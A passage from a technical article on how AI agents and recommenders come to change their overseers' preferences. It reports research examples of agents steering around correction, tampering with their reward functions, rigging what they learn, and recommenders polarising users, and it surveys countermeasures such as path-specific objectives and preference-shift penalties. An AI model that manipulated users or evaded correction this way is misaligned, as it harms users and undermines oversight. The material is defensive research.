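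Learning more about the outcome wouldn't correct the viewer's verdict the way it corrected the shoppers'. The viewer may already know exactly how many paperclips they have made and what they gave up to make them. A system trained on the viewer's approval would have no incentive to warn anyone about the advert.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose comparing the viewer with the people they might have become. Beforehand, the viewer doesn't mind which of many adverts they see. Almost all the future selves who saw a different advert would think a life of making paperclips was pretty bad, and only the self who saw this one approves. The average judgment of all these selves therefore counts against the advert, even if nobody can explain how the advert works. The proposal relies on manipulation being rare, as it normally happens only when someone has chosen an action very carefully for its effect.

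But unusual outcomes can have innocent causes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that people might slowly lose their sanity in most possible atmospheres. The sane self who breathed normal air would then be the exception, and the average would favour madness. So they would let other evidence override the average, such as how closely each situation resembles the conditions to which people are adapted. The student who came to love string quartets may be another exception. If she had been equally willing to take any of twenty courses, and only one would have led her to quartets, her love of them would look as suspicious as the love of paperclips. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the idea as their best current guess and say it would take much more work to make it precise.

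### Predictions from hindsight, choices in foresight

A system can learn from what happened after its actions without letting the people affected choose its goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI learns from experience to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted video and judge it before the AI acts, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted result they like best. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted result of taking actions *a* in situation *s*, the two possible rules are:

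Choice in foresight: maximise *H*_now(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

Choice in hindsight: maximise *H*_later(what actually happened).

*H*_now is people's judgment before the action and *H*_later is their judgment afterwards. The first rule is a hybrid because it uses hindsight to make predictions and foresight to choose. A new user can learn from predictions based on earlier users that the watch advert leads to an obsession, and can then turn the advert down.

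The hybrid also reduces a drawback of MONA, which relies on the overseer to recognise a good action in advance. A Go expert who saw no point in AlphaGo's 37th move could still approve of it if a reliable model predicted that it would win the game, because the expert would only have to understand the result.

However, this makes the choice only as good as the predicted evidence. The AI might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the cameras show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. In either case, the predicted video would look perfect. Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about getting the predictor to reveal such facts that the cameras don't show. Its proposed methods could expose a fake diamond, but they are not meant to detect subtle manipulation. A person's change of mind may have causes that the person can't understand, and these methods wouldn't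 show whether a clever plan or chance produced it.

### How foresight slides back into hindsight

The paperclip case is easy for the hybrid, because people who see the predicted future can tell that something has gone wrong. In *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, Jonathan Uesato considers futures that are harder to judge. These might contain unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms, and people whose preferences would seem strange today. Present-day evaluators might not know whether those people are happy because life has gone well or because something has manipulated them.

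Evaluators in this position may be tempted to rank futures by how happy their inhabitants seem. If they did, they would still choose before the action, but the inhabitants' changed preferences would determine the choice, so the paperclip advert would score well again. Uesato calls this "hindsight creep".

The same thing can happen through the evidence that evaluators receive. If the predictor forecasts only the review that a future person will write, an evaluator who reads "best thing that ever happened to me" has little to go on except the reviewer's opinion. The system then has an incentive to produce people who write glowing reviews. Uesato therefore prefers evidence closer to the events, such as predicted camera footage. But if all that evaluators understand in the footage is future people writing reviews, it is no better than the reviews.

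The shopping experiment avoided this by showing evaluators whether the television met the requirement. If the world model had output only the customer's later five-star rating of the shop, evaluators would have relied on the customer's standards at that later time. That would make little difference for televisions, but it would bring back the problem in the watch advert example.

Another option is to apply the idea behind decoupled approval to whole futures, with people in one future judging a different one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest something similar. Uesato thinks this is about as difficult as ordinary foresight, because the judges still have to understand a world very different from their own. One of the three replied to Uesato that future judges would at least have learned a lot in the meantime, even if they knew no more about the alternative.

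### Deferring one short step at a time

The same reply suggests a way to judge a distant future without asking people today to understand it. Someone today may not be able to tell whether life in 2030 is going well, but someone in 2029 probably can. So the person in 2029 judges 2030, once someone in 2028 has confirmed that 2029 is going well, and so on back to the present.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a version that works in 24-hour steps. The AI predicts several people its user might be tomorrow, depending on what it does today. For example, the user might eat dinner after the AI locks the door, or miss a meal after it leaves the door unlocked. The user compares these possible selves and chooses one to trust with the next decision. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one judges what the AI should do now. The user can also pick someone else,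 for example if they expect to die or think another person would choose more wisely.

This differs from asking the converted user whether the advert was good, because an earlier self has to approve each judge before that judge gets any authority. A user who doesn't want to become obsessed with watches can refuse to give authority to a future self who is. The AI also doesn't need to know what people will want in the distant future. It can keep them safe, preserve their options and wait for them to decide.

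The weakness is that small errors can accumulate. If each daily handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a harmful change that nobody later corrected, the chance of at least one such mistake within a year would be about 31%. An agent trying to mislead the judges could also spread a change over many days, as with Hugh and the watch articles. Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledge the risk of accumulated errors but consider it almost unavoidable, since people already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary life, but it is less reassuring when a capable system is predicting every possible tomorrow and could search for the changes people are least likely to notice.

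The reply to Uesato therefore adds a second safeguard. People would decide in advance which influences they welcome and avoid the rest, rather than check each of the AI's actions for manipulation, which might be too subtle to find. The eighteen-year-old could choose to be influenced by a music teacher and by recordings, but not by adverts tailored to her. The reply's author admits that drawing up such a list would be hard, because people develop their views by talking and competing with one another, and some people on the list may have AI advisers helping them to persuade.

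### Using later knowledge without later wants

The most useful rule for a developer is to judge an action using facts learned after it and wants held before it. The developer finds out what happened to earlier users, or simulates it, and tells someone the action hasn't yet affected, who then rates the action by what they want now. The facts should include how earlier users felt, but their satisfaction shouldn't be used as the rating. Someone considering the watch advert might learn that most viewers were delighted, spent several months' salary and saw less of their friends. A person who would like an absorbing hobby might accept the advert, and others would refuse it.

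The rule works well when the person's goal is settled and the outcome is easy to describe, as with televisions, medicines and chess moves.

It works less well when someone gains new knowledge and new wants together. The convert's new view that a fine watch marks a serious person could count as either, and the rating may depend on which the developer chooses. The earlier wants may also be the problem. Accurate forecasts won't help Charlie, the user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, if he judges the forecasts by those patterns.

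A forecast also cannot teach the eighteen-year-old to hear what older students hear in string quartets. She may do better with a short step, so a developer could ask whether she is willing to take lessons for one term and let the person she is afterwards decide about the next. She can say yes without already loving quartets. The developer could ask the user the same question about a term of watch adverts, and the user would probably say no.

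## Keeping the agent from planning to change its overseer

Careful ratings alone can't stop an agent from working out that a changed overseer would be easier to please. A developer can also leave the ratings as they are and change what the agent adds up when it compares plans, so that changing the overseer doesn't raise a plan's total.

### Scoring the future by today's reward function

As the comparison with wireheading showed, an agent that scores plans with its current reward function has little reason to tamper with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and work out the conditions under which it holds. If θₜ is the reward function in force at step *t*, and *s*ₜ is the state of the world, then at step *k* the agent stops maximising the first of these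 sums and maximises the second:

Ordinary agent: Σₜ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ), for all steps *t* after *k*.

Current-reward agent: Σₜ *R*(θₖ; *s*ₜ), for all steps *t* after *k*.

An assistant that plans in the second way withholds the watch advert. At the next step, it uses the preferences the user has by then. Carroll and colleagues note that one version of this method is essentially their initial-reward objective with the starting point moved forward at every step. Moving the starting point helps Derek, the would-be poet, because the assistant stops encouraging him once he dislikes a poet's life. But if stopping revives his ambition, the assistant will push him into poetry again.

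The agent's later actions will follow the overseer's later preferences, and how the agent treats correction depends on whether it plans for that change. Suppose an assistant books ten evenings of music for the eighteen-year-old who finds string quartets dull. By her present tastes, a pop concert scores 8 and a quartet scores 2. She is considering a course that would make her love quartets. If she took it, the assistant would then book quartets instead of pop concerts.

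An agent that accounts for the change when planning expects 80 points if she skips the course. If she takes it, the agent expects only 20, because it would then book quartets, which it scores by her present tastes. So it gains 60 points by talking her out of the course. An agent that ignores the change when planning plans as if it will keep booking pop concerts whether or not she takes the course. It expects 80 points either way, so it has no reason to interfere, and it books quartets once her tastes have changed.

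Everitt and colleagues show the same contrast in a small grid world, where a faulty reward function favours rocks over diamonds. The user corrects the fault if the agent walks past. An agent that considers this correction when planning avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores it when planning makes no detour, gets corrected and gathers diamonds. An ordinary agent changes its own reward function to favour both and collects everything.

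Ignoring future changes also has drawbacks. The agent may carry rocks to the goal and later have to carry them out again. It also gains nothing by protecting the overseer's preferences, even if someone else is about to manipulate them. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A reward function stored in a file on a server might meet this condition, but a person's preferences don't, because they affect what the person buys, reads and does. In the example of the man who drank too little water, the assistant scored the result by his original preferences but still had a reason to change them, because his anxiety made him drink.

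### Leaving out effects that pass through the person

A causal diagram shows where the agent's reason to control the user's preferences comes from. It has one point each for the agent's action, the user's preferences, the rest of the world and the agent's score, with an arrow wherever one can directly affect another. The action affects the world, and the world affects the score. The action also affects the preferences, which affect the score directly through the user's ratings and indirectly through what the user does. The agent can have a reason to control the preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through the preferences to its score.

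Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving such chains out of the agent's calculation. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Preferences are a clear example, since few designers would want to write down which ones users should have. If *Z*ₐ stands for the user's preferences after action *a*, and *Z*₀ for what they would have been after some default action, the two calculations are:

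Ordinary objective: maximise E[*U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ)].

Path-specific objective: maximise E[*U*(*a*, *Z*₀)].

Here *U* is the total score. With the ratings from the first watch example (6 for an ordinary reply, 2 for the advert and 9 for each reply after conversion), the effect of starting with the advert over ten exchanges is

(2 + 9 × 9) − 10 × 6 = 83 − 60 = +23.

To find the path-specific effect, hold the user's preferences where they would have been after an ordinary reply. The nine later replies then score 6 each:

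(2 + 9 × 6) − 10 × 6 = 56 − 60 = −4.

The 27 points that came from converting the user have disappeared, so the assistant doesn't show the advert. Investments that don't change the user's preferences still count. If the assistant spends the first exchange setting up a calendar, which the user rates 2, and this makes later replies worth 7 each, the total is 65 and the effect is still +5.

The method also removes the assistant's reason to frighten the man who drinks too little. With his preferences held at the baseline, he drinks the same amount however anxious the assistant tries to make him. The natural-shifts objective doesn't remove that reason, because it scores outcomes by his baseline preferences but still counts the extra water he drinks out of anxiety.

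An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond when something other than its own actions changes the delicate part of the world. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

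The designer has to choose the baseline. They can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or freeze preferences at their present value. Freezing them is the easiest to compute, but is suitable only if preferences would have changed little anyway.

Experiments also generally can't measure these effects beyond a single step. A developer can show a user the advert and record their later ratings, but can't also record how the user would have rated the same later events had the advert not converted them. The developer therefore needs a simulation or assumptions about how people change, and the method is only as good as those.

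### Learning what the overseer wants without choosing the answer

Some agents have to act on what their overseer wants while still learning what that is. Asking the overseer a question can then both inform the agent and determine what it will be scored on. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier and scores 10, while succeeding as a doctor scores 1. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say.

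| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child picks the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The odds are even either way, but the choice matters if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |

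A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. In symbols, with *h* for everything the agent has done and seen and μ for the environment, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

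Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss will decide whether a chess program plays white with the goal "white wins" or black with the goal "black wins". Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. The chance of having the goal "white wins" is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the program does better by swapping, because making its own side lose is much easier than winning.

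Riggable processes can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both careers, the child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than the doctor's 1. In a grid-world version, an agent could also go straight for the money without asking either parent, and each career then determined half its score. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned not to ask. It earned 4.9 points by its own count, but −0.1 by the answer the parents would have given. An assistant could similarly learn to avoid asking a question if the user's answer would make its job harder.

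Armstrong and colleagues show that a hypothetical question can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, but the agent can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own. For the user who might see the watch advert, the equivalent question is what they would want if they had never used the assistant.

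However, such an agent can ignore genuine corrections. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may disregard an update that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case. For example, if the assistant tells a user about a product recall and the user changes their order, the assistant might keep acting on the original order because the user would not have changed it without hearing about the recall. Letting people modify the learning process as it runs would avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues say that doing so almost certainly makes the process riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that developers will replace that process, so it has no reason to resist the change.

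In an early post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong looked for a sign of manipulation that didn't require defining a hypothetical person. If an AI is working to give someone particular values, a small change in its own goals should lead it to give them different ones. He therefore proposed that people's final values shouldn't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. Suppose watch lovers give an assistant 9 points a reply and gardeners give it 6. If swapping those scores would make it turn users into gardeners, it is choosing their tastes to raise its own score. But Armstrong saw that the test would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men, because people who agree to anything would suit an AI with almost any goal.

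### Shortening the planning horizon

MONA trains an agent one step at a time so that it can't plan to profit from a changed overseer. The theorem that Carroll and colleagues prove about real-time reward covers the opposite case, in which the horizon is very long. The person starts in cognitive state θ₀ and moves permanently to θ₁ if the agent takes a certain action. There are finitely many possible states, and nothing happens by chance. Let *r̄*₁ be the best average score per step the agent can get in the long run after changing the person, and *r̄*₀ the best it can get without ever changing them. Then:

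If *r̄*₁ > *r̄*₀, there is some horizon beyond which every optimal policy changes the person.

An agent that plans far enough ahead can benefit from changing the person, because the loss is limited while the gains keep accumulating. The watch advert loses 4 points once and gains 3 in each later exchange. Even if it gained only 0.1 each time, it would gain more than it lost over 42 exchanges. A smaller gain only means that the agent has to plan further ahead.

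Shortening the horizon can also make influence more attractive. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a system can show a user clickbait or news. Clickbait scores well immediately but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting user gives clickbait 8 and news 6, while a disillusioned user gives them 2 and 3.

An agent that looks one step ahead shows the trusting user clickbait. An agent that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because that can earn 6 + 8 = 14, while starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 3 = 11. If it plans two steps ahead again at every step, it keeps choosing news and never shows the clickbait it planned to show second. But if the interaction ends after two steps, the agent shows clickbait at the second.

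Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could let a recommender discover slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. A longer horizon can therefore make new kinds of influence possible, give existing kinds time to increase the agent's reward, or include later losses that outweigh those gains. A developer would have to know which kinds of influence are available to the agent before choosing a horizon.

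It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender seems short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time, but it makes each choice by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. If the developer keeps retraining it on the results of its own recommendations, each version learns which videos lead to long sessions given what the previous version would show next. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

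### Incentives and present-day language models

These results describe the best policy under an objective, but a trained model may not follow that policy. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) evaluated manipulation by frontier language models in six tasks. In four of them, the incentive was only a statement in the prompt that restated or stressed the model's goal, and it barely changed how much the models manipulated. The paper distinguishes such statements from incentives built into a task's rewards, and does not conclude that incentives in general have no effect.

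Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences models reveal when choosing between outcomes also motivate them elsewhere, for example when they are offered a preferred outcome in return for better work. They conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference will act as an incentive in other settings. Neither study tested the planning methods above, but both are reasons to examine the training reward instead of relying on a prompt or a model's stated preferences.

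### Influence as a side effect

An agent that gains nothing by changing its overseer may still change them while pursuing something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an outcome as intentional only if it helps the agent achieve its goal. By that definition, a path-specific objective rules out intentional changes to the overseer's preferences but not accidental ones. The other methods have the same limit, since Derek's assistant didn't aim to make him unhappy and the clickbait system didn't aim to disillusion anyone.

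Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences in many directions. But showing that something is stable is much harder than finding a case where it isn't.

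They found such a case in their own test, which simulated recommenders choosing among ten types of article for ten types of user. Every so often, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

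Side effects can also be systematic and large. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that picks the most interesting article each time would then radicalise the user even if it gained nothing by doing so. To prevent this, a developer has to estimate how the recommendations will change people and penalise the recommendations for the change itself.

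## Estimating and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the first full procedure for predicting how a recommender will change people's preferences and penalising it for the change. Recommenders are the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see. Before releasing a new one, the developer predicts how it would change users' preferences and compares that change with changes that seem safe. If the two differ too much, the developer can retrain the recommender with a penalty for the change.

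### How recommenders come to change their users

A recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks can raise that score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news site to see when training leads a recommender to do the second. In the simulation, seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often.

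Krueger and colleagues found that an ordinary recommender that learned from one click at a time caused some drift in users' interests. They then trained twenty recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Interests drifted faster and further, although the recommenders were still judged on accuracy. The copying favoured recommenders that had already made their audience more predictable. The audience also typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A penalty on changes within each person would miss this shrinkage, because the interests of the users who left hadn't changed.

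Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a strategy with distinct stages. Their recommender chose 30 political posts for each simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Because there is evidence that opposing views can polarise people, they designed the simulation so that partisan users became more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing the other side's, up to a 75% chance.

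The recommender learned to maximise clicks. It spent roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out which side a user was on, mostly showed the other side's posts in the second quarter, and mostly showed posts from the user's own side in the second half. One simulated user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring this user to the limit, the recommender could expect 1 click from those ten and 15 from the next twenty posts, compared with 12 clicks in total if it showed thirty left-wing posts instead.

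A much simpler recommender, which chose ten posts at random and then kept to the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. Yet the trained system learned the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will avoid changing users' preferences just because doing so gains little.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues reported that most recommenders in use didn't plan this far ahead and optimised only short-term engagement. But, as Carroll and colleagues had warned in 2023, repeatedly retraining and adjusting a recommender to earn more can favour long-term manipulation even if no version plans for it. The copying step in the news simulation had the same effect on a small scale.

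### Predicting preferences from choices

The 2022 procedure represents a user's preferences as a vector *u*, a list of numbers, and each item of content as another vector *x*. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product of the two vectors, *u*·*x*. If the two numbers in *u* stand for interest in politics and in gardening, a user with *u* = (0.8, 0.6) has an engagement of 0.8 with an article purely about politics and 0.6 with one purely about gardening.

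The developer can see only which items a user picks from each list, or slate, that the recommender offers. To work back from choices to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know how one leads to the other:

P(user picks *x* from slate *s*) ∝ (share of *s* that *x* takes up) × e^(β*u*·*x*).

The number β measures how consistently people pick what they prefer. If the two articles are equally common, the user above picks politics 55% of the time when β is 1 and 69% of the time when it is 4.

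A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates their next preferences. The formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training corrects the network when the user picks something else. Nobody has to tell the network what anyone's preferences were. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer does the following:

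1. The network estimates a user's preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice using the predicted probabilities.
4. The slate and the choice join the history, and the process repeats.

Averaging many such futures shows how the user's preferences would probably change. Existing users may already have changed under earlier recommenders, so a forecast that starts today could include past damage in its baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore train further networks to estimate what a user wanted before their first visit and to simulate what would have happened from there with a different recommender.

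The estimates depend heavily on the assumed link between choices and preferences. Someone who picks politics 69% of the time could have a mild preference and follow it consistently, or a strong preference and choose carelessly. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates were robust to a moderately wrong β but got worse as the error grew. Predictions of choices also got worse, which would alert a developer. However, different preferences can sometimes produce exactly the same choices, and then a developer can't use clicks to tell them apart.

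Engagement may also be a poor guide to what people want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes users who decide deliberately whether to start listening to or watching something, but whose impulses determine how long they continue. For example, a person may want calm music while working but listen for longer to a distracting favourite singer. A developer who inferred *u* from listening time would conclude that this person preferred the singer. A penalty based on that estimate would then favour the singer and discourage a move towards the calm music the person wanted.

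### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", changes in preferences they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as a warning. They do this without defining what makes a preference shift good. The crudest safe shift is no change, which makes the user's initial preferences, *u*₀, the baseline.

The other is natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything on the platform and take it all in. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. Write these as *n*ₜ at step *t*. If *x*ₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender being assessed, and *v*ₜ stands for either baseline, the distance from it is

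*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*v*ₜ].

The distance is large when people enjoy what they pick but would not have enjoyed it with their safe preferences. Subtracting *c*₁ times the distance from initial preferences and *c*₂ times the distance from natural ones gives the penalised objective:

Σₜ E[(1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂)*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + *c*₁*x*ₜ·*u*₀ + *c*₂*x*ₜ·*n*ₜ].

Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally by setting both *c*₁ and *c*₂ to one third, so the objective is the average of the real-time, initial and natural-shifts rewards they later compared. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ added up to 1, the user's present preferences would not count.

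### What happened in the simulation

Checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users. The simulation represented preferences and content as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two pointed the same way. The users' preferences started near 130°. The simulation followed an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences, so users tended to move towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

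Two regions of the circle attracted users, around 80° and 270°. Users there chose more consistently, which let a recommender get more engagement from them, especially at 270°. An item at 270° scores −0.77 for a user at 130° but 1 for a user who has moved to 270°. With a random feed, preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80°.

The networks were trained on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten interactions long, and checked on the other 2,500. In the first comparison, the recommenders trained on the simulated users instead of the learned model. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximised only the next step's score.

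| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users towards 270° and got the most engagement, but their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users much closer to both baselines.

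The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising might not accept.

The equal weights matter less to this comparison. If both baselines had the same weight relative to engagement, the penalised long-horizon recommender would beat the unpenalised one whenever that weight was above about 0.19. The weights would matter more for a user whose tastes had changed for good reasons.

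The penalised recommender's users made picks that scored 5.28 by their preferences at the time but 6.21 by their initial ones, so the "distance" from their initial preferences was −0.93. On average, it was serving people's old tastes better than their current ones, which is a mild form of lock-in. Krueger and colleagues had anticipated this problem in a footnote. They wrote that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same, and is often better, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A recommender that relies on an old model of their tastes would keep showing them little about it.

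The formula can also miss changes, because it compares scores only for the items people pick. If a feed of only sport made someone lose interest in the news but didn't change how much they liked sport, the distance would be zero.

### Training inside the learned user model

A real developer couldn't safely train a recommender by trying it out on the public, so it would have to train against the learned model. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders this way, then tested them on the simulated users the model was built to imitate. The penalised recommender scored 5.48 on engagement, 5.61 by initial preferences and 4.43 by preferences under a random feed. The sum was 15.52, almost as high as when it trained directly on those users. The unpenalised recommender's sum was 3.36.

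The learned model was less reliable for auditing. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and its score by preferences under a random feed at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The model made a similar error for the unpenalised recommender trained directly on the simulated users. It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so a developer using it to choose between them would have chosen well. A developer who required a positive score on each baseline would not have approved the first unpenalised recommender, because the model estimated its score by initial preferences at −0.80, but one who relied only on the random-feed baseline would have released it.

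Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that long-horizon training would reward shifting preferences. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people can close the app. Half of the histories came from a nearly random recommender, which made it easier to predict the effects of a random feed. A platform that has never shown people random content would have to predict those effects from much less relevant records.

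### Whether a random feed is neutral

Choosing recommendations at random stops them from being selected for a goal, but they can still change users' preferences. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) discusses the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. It cites research on adverts and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

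A random feed therefore pushes people towards whatever the platform has most of. Suppose that four fifths of a site's posts are angry and one fifth are about gardening, and that each post a user sees raises their liking for that kind of post by 0.2 points. Ten random posts would, on average, raise the user's liking for angry posts by 1.6 points and for gardening posts by 0.4. A recommender that kept the user's tastes balanced would depart from this baseline and be penalised.

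If people's own choices are the baseline, it may be more radical than what a recommender would show them. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of a study of the site, as saying that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. This concerns what people watch rather than what they come to want, but if a recommender does moderate people's preferences, penalising it for changing them would discourage that too.

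Another obvious baseline is a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

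This asymmetry matters for any penalty, because a company that turned its algorithm off for some current users and measured little change might conclude that the algorithm had little influence, when it had already changed them. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that earlier experiments on Meta's platforms couldn't rule this out. On X, according to Nature Asia, the algorithmic feed also made users more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts could keep appearing after users switched to the chronological feed. The X experiment supports estimating what people wanted before their first visit, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so accurately.

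### Missing tests on real users

Real influence can be too small for such a method to detect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using deliberately one-sided recommendations, and found limited effects on people's attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the results can't rule out slower changes. A penalty would have to work on those slower changes, which are the hardest to measure.

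No published experiment appears to have tested a preference-shift penalty on live users. Researchers may not need a platform's cooperation to run one. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes researchers who altered the feeds of 1,256 US users on X without the platform's help and found that the ranking affected political hostility. A similar approach could compare an ordinary ranking with a penalised one. Researchers would still need to measure preferences by something other than clicks, such as repeated surveys, to learn whether the penalty had protected what people cared about.

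### An influence budget

With a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can pay for any change in the user. The limit on preference change in Constructive Alignment, the framework that Kanwal and Tran propose, allows no such trade. If Δₜ is the gap at step *t* between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline, the system must satisfy both

Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σₜ Δₜ ≤ *B*.

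*B* limits the total influence over the whole interaction, and δ_max limits the influence at each step. Kanwal and Tran propose the framework but report no experiments with it.

An invented example shows how the budget works. The eighteen-year-old who finds string quartets dull rates them 2 out of 10, and would still do so in six weeks if left alone. An assistant offers her a music course that raises her rating by a point a week. Another user rates expensive watches 2 out of 10, and a series of adverts raises that rating at the same pace. The developer has set the cap at 4 and the budget at 12.

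| Week | Liking for quartets or watches | Gap from baseline | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 21 |

In the fifth week, the adverts and the course both exceed the cap and the budget. If the developer raises the cap to 6 and the budget to 21 so that the student can finish the course, the adverts can run to the end too, because the calculation does not distinguish a love of quartets from an obsession with watches.

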